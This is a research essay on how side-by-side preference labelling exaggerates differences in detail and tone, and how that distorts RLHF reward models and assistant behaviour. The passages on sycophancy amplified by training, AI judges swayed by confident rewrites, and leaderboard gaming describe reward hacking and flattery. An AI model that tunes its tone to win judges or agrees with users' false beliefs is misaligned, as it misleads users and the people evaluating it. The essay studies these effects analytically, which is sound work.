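People are more likely to compare when the model they use changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which many people had been using, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, often that the new model felt colder, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. These users could notice a difference without seeing two answers side by side, because they remembered months of earlier conversations. Someone who first tried ChatGPT that September had no such memories and might not have found the same GPT-5 answer cold.

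Comparison was only one possible cause of the reaction. Users had also lost something they were attached to, without being asked, and some had built their working habits around it. People who complain in public aren't a random sample of users. Missing the old model also doesn't prove that its answers were better for them, especially as OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April for flattering users too much.

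A developer could learn more by moving a random half of its existing users to a new model and tracking satisfaction in both groups for several months. If the users who moved were less satisfied at first but caught up later, they were probably comparing the new model with their memories of the old one, or needed time to get used to it. If they stayed less satisfied, the new model probably suited them less well in ordinary use. The developer would have to keep counting users who left, because satisfaction could otherwise appear to recover when the unhappiest users had simply gone.

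Expectations could also affect new and existing users differently. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow say that when people have only heard about something, from a label or an advertisement, their ratings usually move towards what they heard, but when they have tried something else first, their ratings usually move away from that earlier experience. Praise for a new model might therefore make it seem better to new users, while fond memories of the old model might make the new one seem worse to existing users.

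Even a user who does compare makes a different comparison from a labeller's. The labeller can see that one answer about a lease lists two more exceptions than the other. A user comparing a new model with last year's remembers roughly how the old one talked to her. She may notice at once that the new one is less friendly and never notice that its answer leaves out exceptions. Labels could therefore exaggerate small differences in content, as Hsee and Zhang's theory suggests, and still underestimate how much a change of tone will bother regular users.

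### A phrase that wears thin

Regular users can also become irritated by something that is harmless in any one answer. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). It is useful when X is a real possibility. If a user says that upgrading her computer's processor didn't help, an assistant can sensibly reply that the problem is not the processor but the disk. If nobody has mentioned the processor, "not the processor" only corrects a mistake that nobody made.

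Peng and colleagues collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models and found the construction between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as in a collection of human writing. They had a Claude model classify 307 of the uses and audited its labels. Only 1.3% were wrong, for example because they rejected something true. But 52.8% were correct and unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by human writers.

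AI judges don't seem to penalize the construction when it is unnecessary. Peng and colleagues took answers that included an unnecessary correction and asked two models to compare each original with a version that simply stated Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a clear preference for the original, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.63 and GPT-6.1-sol 0.52. Both rated the construction about as highly when it was unnecessary as when it was useful. People might judge differently. Chinese commentators single the construction out as a sign of chatbot writing, but that doesn't show how many readers are annoyed by it.

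Suppose, with invented numbers, that a turn of phrase improves an answer by 1 point the first time someone reads it, and that each earlier encounter reduces that gain by 0.1 points. By the twelfth time, the phrase makes the answer slightly worse, and after 22 answers the reader would have been better off overall without it. A single comparison of two answers captures only the initial gain, unless the judge is already tired of the phrase.

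To correct this error, the judge would need to read many answers from the same model, as users do. Showing the judge one answer at a time wouldn't correct it, because distinction bias isn't the cause. Labellers do read a lot of answers, and may tire of a phrase sooner than users do. But if both answers in a pair contain the phrase, a label that records only which answer they preferred can't show that it annoyed them.

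## When an exaggerated difference changes what a reward model learns

A label that records only the preferred answer also leaves out how much better the labeller thought it was, which removes some of the exaggeration that Hsee and Zhang describe. For example, a labeller comparing two correct answers to a tenant's question about her lease may overrate the extra exceptions listed in the longer one. If the tenant would be even slightly happier with the longer answer, the labeller is still right to pick it.

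Exaggerating an option's advantage can reverse a label only if that option also has a drawback for the advantage to outweigh. In the chocolate study, the drawback was the unpleasant memory that came with the larger chocolate, and for a longer answer it could be a mistake.

The drawback could also be the time it takes to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exception adds 0.2 points to a tenant's satisfaction and the time spent reading it takes away 0.3. She would be better off with the shorter answer. A labeller who allows for the reading time but values each exception at 1 point will choose the longer one. A labeller who values the exceptions correctly but ignores the reading time, perhaps because she is paid to read, will also choose the longer one. This second mistake isn't distinction bias, because she hasn't exaggerated the value of the exceptions.

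### How agreement becomes magnitude

One label shows only an order, but thousands of labels also show how consistently labellers prefer one kind of answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model turns that consistency into a gap between scores. If a share p of labels favours an answer, the gap that fits them best is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 55% gives a gap of 0.2, 73% gives 1, and 88% gives 2.

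Suppose one extra exception is worth 0.2 points to someone who reads an answer alone and 1 point to someone who compares two answers side by side. Labellers who judged as users do would pick the longer answer 55% of the time. Labellers who compare would pick it 73% of the time, if their judgements are otherwise equally variable. Most labels favour the better answer in both cases, but in the second the reward model learns to score an extra exception five times as highly.

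Developers rarely collect enough labels on a pair of responses to measure how much labelers agree about it. Real datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two responses (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*). But developers fit one reward model to all the pairs, so if longer answers win 73% of the time across many different questions, the model can still learn that pattern.

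Labels on pairs with no trade-off can therefore cause a reward model to misjudge a pair that involves a trade-off. Imagine training data with only two kinds of pair. In the first, one answer is longer because it includes one more exception, and it wins 73% of the time. In the second, only one answer is correct, and it wins 88% of the time. A reward model that scores answers by adding up the values of their features will value an exception at 1 and correctness at 2. It will then score a wrong answer with three exceptions above a correct answer with none, even though most labellers chose the better answer in both kinds of training pair.

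Agreement is a poor measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements about the same value.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects collect several judgements on a pair but keep only the majority's choice, discarding how many labellers agreed. With a large enough panel, an answer is almost certain to win whether 55% or 73% of labellers prefer it, so the exaggeration no longer affects the label. But if most labellers prefer the worse answer, a majority vote makes the mistake look more certain than it was.

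### A wrong answer with more detail

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) suggests a general way to represent such errors. Each feature of an answer has a true weight, and a cognitive bias multiplies some of these weights when people label. The labels then follow the distorted weights, even though the benefit to people depends on the true ones.

The following example uses invented numbers. A tenant asks how much notice she must give. Answer A gives the wrong period and adds three details, about the deposit, cleaning and keys. Answer B gives only the correct period. Correctness is worth 2 points in both joint and separate evaluation. Each added detail is worth 1 point in joint evaluation and 0.2 points in separate evaluation.

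| | Answer A (wrong, detailed) | Answer B (correct, bare) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correctness | 0 | 2 |
| Value of detail when compared | 3 | 0 |
| Value of detail when read alone | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total when compared | 3 | 2 |
| Total when read alone | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When labellers compare the two answers, A scores 1 point higher, so it gets 73% of the labels. But a tenant who received only one answer would be 1.4 points better off with B.

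### From scores to the answers users receive

Developers usually train the assistant to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with, which researchers call the reference policy. If training works perfectly, the probability of giving answer y becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives the answer, r(y) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a larger β in their version means stronger optimisation.)

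Suppose the untrained assistant gives A and B equally often, and β is 1. Training on the joint labels multiplies the odds of A by e^(3−2), or about 2.7, so the assistant gives A 73% of the time. The average value to tenants who read one answer is then 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 2.0, or about 0.98.

| | Share of wrong answers | Average separate value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 1.30 |
| After training on joint labels | 73% | 0.98 |
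| After training on separate values | 20% | 1.72 |

Tenants would have been better off if the developer had not trained the assistant on these labels at all. More generally, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that this kind of training shifts a model towards whatever weights its reward contains, which helps when those weights match the objective in use.

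The damage depends on how often the assistant made the mistake before training. If it gave the wrong answer only 10% of the time, the joint labels would raise that to 23% and reduce the average value from 1.86 to 1.68. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar result for assistants that agree with users' false beliefs. Training changes behaviour little if the assistant almost always or almost never agreed with those beliefs beforehand.

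Shapira and colleagues also tested whether a gap in scores predicts how behaviour changes. They sorted questions by whether a reward model scored answers that agreed with a user's mistake above answers that corrected it, then used best-of-n sampling. As n grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and less common on the others. This supports the claim that score gaps predict changes in behaviour, though it doesn't show that side-by-side comparison caused the gaps.

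Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. If the untrained assistant in the lease example generates four responses, at least one will be answer A 94% of the time, and the system will choose it. The average value falls to 0.69. But if the exaggeration were too small to put A ahead, the system would choose B whenever it appeared, as it would with accurate scores.

### Where the harm disappears

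The table below varies only how much labellers value each level of detail when they compare answers. Because β is 1 and the starting odds are equal, A's share of the labels is also its share of the trained assistant's answers.

| Joint value of one level of detail | Share of labels for A | Average separate value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no exaggeration) | 20% | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.47 |
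| 0.67 | 50% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.63 |

Training does more harm than good only when labellers value a level of detail at more than two-thirds of a point, which is over three times its separate value. Below that, exaggeration only reduces the benefit. If they value it at 0.5 points, for example, training still makes tenants better off, by 0.17 points instead of 0.42.

More generally, let A have d more levels of detail than B, let correctness be worth c, and let each level be worth w jointly and s separately. Labellers favour the answer that is worse in use when

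$$s\,d < c < w\,d$$

In the lease example, that means correctness must be worth between 0.6 and 3 points. If it were worth 4, most labellers would choose B despite exaggerating the value of detail. If it were worth less than 0.6, tenants who each read only one answer would also be more satisfied with A.

With a weaker penalty, reversing the order of the responses does much more harm, but exaggerating the size of the difference between them matters less. With β at 0.1 and detail worth 0.5 in side-by-side comparison, the assistant almost always gives B, and the average value is 1.99 out of a maximum of 2. With detail worth 1, it almost always gives A, and the average is 0.60. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that scores can identify the best response and still produce the wrong mix of responses when the penalty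 keeps some of the others in use.

So far, each level of detail has added the same value for someone who reads one answer. Hsee and Zhang would expect something closer to a step. Suppose an answer needs one level of detail to seem adequate, that level is worth 0.6 points, and further detail adds nothing. A is still worth 0.6 points and B is still worth 2.0.

If both answers gain one level of detail, labellers still see a difference of three levels and choose A 73% of the time, but someone who reads only one answer now finds either detailed enough. B is worth 2.6 points to that reader, and A is still worth only 0.6. Training on the joint labels reduces the average value from 1.60 to 1.14, a larger loss than before.

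The step can also remove the harm. If tenants disliked a bare answer so much that the first level of detail was worth 2.5 points, then in the original example A would be worth 2.5 and B 2.0. Labellers would be right to choose A, and training on their labels would raise the average value from 2.25 to 2.37. The result depends on whether the two answers fall on the same side of what users consider adequate, and comparison labels don't show where that line is. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the related point that a developer who wants to guarantee a minimum level of welfare must get the scale's zero point from something other than comparison labels.

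### More labels, the same mistake

Random mistakes are easier to deal with. Suppose labellers valued the answers as tenants do, but accidentally recorded the wrong choice 10% of the time. B would win 74% of the labels instead of 80%, and the gap in scores would shrink from 1.4 to about 1.05. This would weaken training somewhat, but B would stay ahead, and with more labels the developer could be more confident of that order.

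When labellers exaggerate the same difference, more labels make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error around A's 73% share is about 9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1. But both samples measure what labellers prefer when they compare, so the extra labels don't correct the exaggeration.

Perhaps only some labellers exaggerate the difference between two answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a formula for a different suspected bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on labellers' judgements. If a bias changes the chance of choosing an answer by δ in a fraction f of the labels, the answer's overall share changes by fδ, however many labels the developer collects.

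In the lease example, an accurate labeller chooses A 20% of the time and one who exaggerates chooses it 73% of the time, so δ is 53 percentage points. A gets most of the labels only if more than about 57% of them come from people who exaggerate. If half do, B still gets a narrow majority. Quality checks that reward agreement wouldn't necessarily help, because once exaggeration is common, accurate labellers are more likely to disagree with the majority.

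Small biases can have large effects if the penalty is weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that raising the share of labels favouring one answer from 50% to 53% changes the gap in scores by only 0.12, yet with a penalty of 0.1 that would more than triple the odds of the favoured answer. They present their account of stressed labellers as a hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

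Labels can also mislead a developer when nobody has misjudged anything. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes an option that 70% of people slightly prefer and 30% strongly dislike. Suppose each person in the majority gains 1 point from it and each person in the minority loses 10. The average effect is a loss of 2.3 points, but the option still wins about 51% of the labels, because the majority chooses it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. Raising the minority's loss from 10 points to 100 would barely change the labels.

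This problem arises because people differ and a label doesn't record how strongly they feel. Distinction bias can occur even if every labeller and every user has the same tastes. A developer could therefore solve either problem and still have the other.

### Whether rankings can recover trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, even under ideal conditions, no training method that uses only rankings of responses can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, two models answer three questions. One model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 points. The other gives slightly better answers to the remaining two questions, with each improvement worth 0.2 points, and so wins two of the three comparisons.

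Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss in value can be large even with unlimited, error-free rankings. In one of their examples, a model can't tell three questions apart, so it has to answer them all with the same strategy. One strategy is the best for two of the questions and the worst for the third, while another is second best for all three. Standard training on comparisons picks the first strategy because it wins on two questions. But the second has a higher total value if it is nearly as good on those two questions and much better on the third. In the worst case, the value lost grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available strategies.

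Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person compared the same answers many times, and her choices varied randomly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, how often she chose each answer would reveal how strongly she preferred it. This no longer works with a mixed population and only a few labels from each person. If 60% of the labels favor one answer, everyone might mildly prefer it, or two groups might strongly disagree.

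Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by comparing the best achievable average utility with what a method achieves in the worst case. If people would choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility. RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

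These worst cases don't show how much value developers lose in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Aouad and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, so the answer most people choose also has the higher average value. Their method fits scores to the direction of the labels and ignores the size of the majority. It recovers the relative importance of different features if values add up in a simple way. In simulations based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%.

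However, none of this corrects distinction bias. If every labeller in the lease example exaggerates the value of detail, their values may well be symmetrical around the wrong average. Even a perfect method would recover a value of 2 for correctness and 1 for detail, and still rank the wrong answer higher.

Asking labellers how strongly they feel wouldn't solve the problem either. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. But the labellers still saw both responses side by side. Someone who overestimates the value of three exceptions will probably also offer too much for them, so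 this method could record the exaggeration more precisely.

### Which value the assistant should aim for

The lease example assumes that the right target is the value of an answer read alone. If tenants usually compared answers, the labellers' values might describe the tenants' experience better. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy might also object to answer A, no matter how much tenants liked it.

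Even when tenants read only one answer, their immediate ratings are the wrong target, since a tenant who doesn't notice the mistake in A might rate it 0.6 for its detail and rate B 0. Training on the joint labels would then raise the average rating from 0.30 to 0.44, while the share of wrong answers rises from 50% to 73%. The 2 points for correctness therefore have to include what happens when the tenant later acts on the answer.

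The example also assumes that values are additive, that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the reward model fits the labels exactly. Real reward models learn from limited data and make other mistakes, which could add to the effect of exaggerated detail or hide it.

The most doubtful assumption may be that comparison magnifies detail but not correctness. A labeller who sees two different notice periods may care more about the error than she otherwise would. If comparison doubled the value labellers place on correctness, from 2 points to 4, B would win 73% of the labels. Training would then raise the average separate value to 1.62, close to the 1.72 that accurate values would produce, even though labellers would still value detail at five times its value to users.

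## Where pairwise labels and single ratings of AI outputs disagree

If side-by-side comparison magnifies differences in detail more than differences in correctness, labellers who see two answers should sometimes prefer the one that gets a lower rating when people see it alone. Researchers can partly test this by collecting both choices and ratings for the same answers.

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected both single ratings and pairwise labels for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B. Thirteen online workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the two answers in each pair together and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item and turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. They did the same with GPT-3.5's judgements of about 42,000 pairs.

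| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie when rated, winner when compared | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner when rated, tie when compared | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods therefore disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs that people judged. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5.) But in most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other didn't. People preferred opposite answers under the two methods only 14.2% of the time.

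The number of ties depends heavily on how researchers ask. People comparing two answers were told to use the "equal" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged raters from giving two answers the same number. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7, so a better answer could not score higher. GPT-3.5 had no "equal" option. It judged each pair in both orders, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order, which happened in 47% of pairs.

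Ratings and pairwise choices both produced a winner, rather than a tie, in 41.5% of the pairs that people judged. The winners differed in about a third of those pairs. Random guessing would make them differ half the time, so the ratings and choices were only loosely related.

### How much of the disagreement is ordinary

People also disagree with each other when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth person's choice matched the majority of the other three, counting half a match when only one side called the answers equal. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between ratings and choices scored the same way. Ratings and choices therefore disagreed no more than different people's choices did.

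That comparison slightly overstates how well the two methods agree. A verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's, so if the method made no difference, two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and an individual. Some of the disagreement may come from the change of method, but the data don't show how much.

Ordinary noise could explain many of the cases where ratings and choices disagree. A fourth person's rating of an answer differed from the other three people's average by 1.08 points. The two answers' ratings were 1.28 points apart on average when the methods disagreed, compared with 1.58 points when they agreed. Most of the disagreements were therefore between answers of similar quality, where small errors can change the winner.

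People don't always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their side-by-side choices after three days, without seeing their first ones. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first found that answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had found it only slightly better.

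In the Alpaca study, people who compared answers picked a winner in 69% of pairs, and the ratings favoured the same answer in about 40% of those. That is well below the 68% in the other study, mainly because so many ratings tied. The two studies used different people and different answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that single ratings miss some preferences that people would repeat if they compared the answers again.

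Bansal and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of choosing between them. They asked people to rate both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. When they turned these ratings into preferences, 58% disagreed with the preferences from the original single ratings. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the change in response format can't explain the whole disagreement. But researchers would need to know how often two sets of single ratings disagree before they could attribute it to seeing the answers together.

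### Detail and accuracy

According to the study's abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred more accurate ones when they compared answers side by side. If that were typical, comparison would help protect tenants from a detailed but wrong answer about a lease. But most of the examples Bansal and colleagues publish show the opposite pattern.

One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a long anecdote that gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them chose the anecdote, one of them because the short question was "kind of boring in comparison". People who saw only one response rated the anecdote 1.7 out of 7 on average and the short question 4.3, because the anecdote broke more of the rules.

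Something similar happened with a question about the *Age of Empires* video games. All three people who compared the two answers chose the one that repeated more of the background text supplied with the question, and praised it as more informative. People who saw that answer alone gave it an average rating of 4, and one complained that it just copied the text. The other answer averaged 5.

In both cases, comparing the answers shifted people towards the fuller one, as Hsee and Zhang's theory would predict. But these are hand-picked examples from a small set in which people explained their judgements. In a larger sample of 1,800 comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, 49.5 words, and longer answers didn't get higher ratings either. Alpaca's answers were all fairly short, so labellers had little chance to reward padding.

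### Which training looks better depends on the test

Developers will care less about individual pairs than about whether an assistant trained on comparisons gives worse answers to people who read one answer at a time. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its ratings. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared these answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

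| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on choices | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Rating one answer at a time | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a model looks better when researchers evaluate it with the kind of feedback that trained it. The top row supports this, but the 0.7-point difference in the bottom row is far too small to be evidence either way, because the margin of error on a single win rate is about 4 points with 553 instructions.

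The bottom row matters more for users who read one answer at a time. By that measure, training on comparisons helped about as much as training on ratings. A developer who relied on the side-by-side test would have overestimated the benefit of training on comparisons, but would have had little reason to regret collecting them.

The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged the answers. With a different type of reward model, training on choices gave a win rate of 47.3% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, against 43.9% for training on ratings. When GPT-3.5 rated answers singly, training on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0%. A similar gap remained when Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models the same way, so the gap probably came from the judgements themselves. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned how GPT-3.5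 judges in one mode and then scored well when GPT-3.5 judged in that mode again.

### Judges that a confident tone distracts

The Alpaca answers differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference led to a preference. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) instead changed an answer's style while trying to keep its content the same. Their judges were four open models, two small and two large, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

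Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more polite, under instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes. The judges evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten answer now won. They did this once with direct comparisons and once with scores from 1 to 7.

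| Style added to the losing answer | Preference changed when comparing | Preference changed when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and authoritative | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Polite and flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were about as easy to sway as the smaller ones. Some of the changes in preference may have been reasonable, since a clearer or more courteous answer to an open-ended question can be better. A neutral rewrite by the same model would show how often rewriting alone changes a preference.

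That defence is harder to make for a second experiment. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that software could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed these instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all three, so every pair was a tie by that standard, even though one answer had an added style.

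Judges called the answers equal in only 2–7% of pairs when comparing them side by side, but gave them matching scores in 85–93% of pairs when scoring them separately. Side-by-side comparison seems to lead judges to pick one answer even when the relevant qualities are equal, and they may then choose based on tone.

Developers could exploit this to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more confident tone, without improving their content. The models rose considerably when AI judges compared answers in pairs, but moved less when the judges scored answers separately.

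### Robust or just insensitive

A judge that gave every answer a 6 would do perfectly on the test with equal answers, because its scores would always tie, whatever the tone. The scores might therefore have matched because tone didn't affect the judges' ratings, or because hardly any feature of the answers did.

To find out, Tripathi and colleagues made one answer worse by having it break one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. When the tone stayed the same, both methods usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate, so they did reflect real faults.

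Those faults were unusually easy to find, though. A judge can see whether an answer has three paragraphs without comparing it with another answer. In Hsee and Zhang's terms, the difference between following an instruction and breaking it is qualitative. The result doesn't show that separate scores would distinguish a clear explanation from a slightly clearer one.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 403 pairs of answers to users whose history the assistant knows. One answer in each pair uses that history appropriately, and the other uses too much of it, too little or the wrong part. When five AI judges scored each answer on its own, they gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they compared the answers side by side, they picked the better one in 89.0% of pairs.

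These scores often tied, but they put the worse answer first in only about 1% of pairs, whereas comparisons did so in 11%. Comparison was still more accurate overall, because a developer who broke the ties by tossing a coin would pick the better answer only about 81% of the time.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that AI judges give similar scores to many different answers, with most scores clustered near the top of the scale. When a judge scored the same answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from its most common score. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured how strongly texts expressed particular values, and scores for the same text ranged from strongly negative to positive, depending on the model. Rankings varied less and agreed better with human labels.

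Seeing a second answer can help judges even when they still have to give scores. *MENLO* (2025) asked AI judges to grade answers in many languages on a five-point scale with detailed criteria. Showing them both answers to a question improved their grading more than giving them three graded examples did. This is good evidence that comparison gives judges useful information, at least for AI judges, because they saw both answers but didn't have to pick a winner.

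But comparing outputs doesn't always help. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to hateful posts. Their comparisons and separate scores didn't differ significantly in how well they agreed with reference labels, even though many of the judges gave every reply the same score.

Comparisons also introduce an error that single scores can't have, because the order of the answers can affect which one wins. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four AI judges compared answers from 12 systems with answers from a fixed baseline. Single scores had bunched near the top of the scale, and comparison largely fixed this. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Averaging over both orders reduces this error but wouldn't correct a preference for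 a confident tone, which is present in either order.

Scoring answers one at a time does not always prevent such preferences either. Peng and colleagues tested five reward models on the "not X, but Y" construction by reversing its two parts to make "Y, not X". Three of the models scored the original order higher in 73–78% of the comparisons that were not ties, even when another model had rated the two versions equal in quality. The reward models may have learned this preference from the pairs of answers in their training data.

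### Length and tone when people vote

None of these judges is a person, and none has to use the answers it judges. The largest public body of evidence on human preferences comes from leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. The organisers use a formula like the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each AI model.

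In August 2024 they introduced an adjustment for style:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma\,(s(A) - s(B))\big)$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the overall strengths of the two models, s measures a feature such as an answer's length or its number of headings and lists, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

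This shows that people who compare answers tend to vote for longer ones, but it doesn't show that comparing causes the preference, because nobody rated the same answers alone. Longer answers may also be more useful. If they are, an adjustment that removes the whole effect of length also removes some of their credit for being useful.

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 shows how much a developer can gain by aiming at such votes. Meta announced with the release that a version of one model, Maverick, had come second on the leaderboard. Meta had tuned this experimental version for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The organisers said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When they tested the public version, it came 32nd.

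The votes can't establish whether this was distinction bias, though voters may have rewarded a manner that would soon annoy them in daily use. Both versions were judged side by side, so the difference between them reflects how Meta trained them, not how people judged them. Some users might have liked the chatty version just as much on its own.

A confident tone can also mislead people. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Hosking and others, who found that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertively written answers. This can happen even when people see only one answer, so it could distort single ratings too.

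### Ratings and preferences for the same items

Researchers need both kinds of judgement on the same answers to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the answers. Nvidia's HelpSteer2, released in 2024, is the best-known dataset of AI text with both. Annotators scored about 20,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, and Nvidia later added preferences between the two answers to each prompt. Nvidia used the data to compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on preferences, and then combined the two approaches. It judged the results mainly with a pairwise test, which measured how often a reward model scored the better of two answers higher.

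In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The same experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared the paintings in pairs. They agreed with each other more when comparing (0.795) than when rating (0.697), on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

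The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them individually on 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, and it remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of comparisons and ratings. They cite a similar result for machine translation, where annotators agreed more when they compared translations than when they marked the errors in each one.

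However, the experts could agree and still be wrong, because they could all exaggerate the same difference. The study came closer to testing accuracy by having the experts discuss the paintings and sort them into high, medium and low quality. By that standard, rankings from comparisons put sets of three paintings in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings. But the experts who set the standard also knew the other paintings, so it doesn't show how good a painting seems on its own, which is how someone who hangs it on a wall will see it.

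The ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores using two different formulas. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale when they were anchored to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and by 0.28 points without those anchors.

### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Single ratings can be unreliable if a person's standards change over time. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends regular audits. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for it in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI replies on a 100-point scale. One person said "Hello" to an assistant on three occasions, got the same short greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50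 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common such differences are. In a broader set of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs.

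They attribute more than half of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion. That is plausible for a greeting. But PRISM generally showed people several replies at once, so the greeting may have appeared beside better replies on one occasion and worse ones on another. If so, the three ratings don't show how consistently someone would rate a reply seen alone.

Drift doesn't always cancel out across many raters. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, and the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

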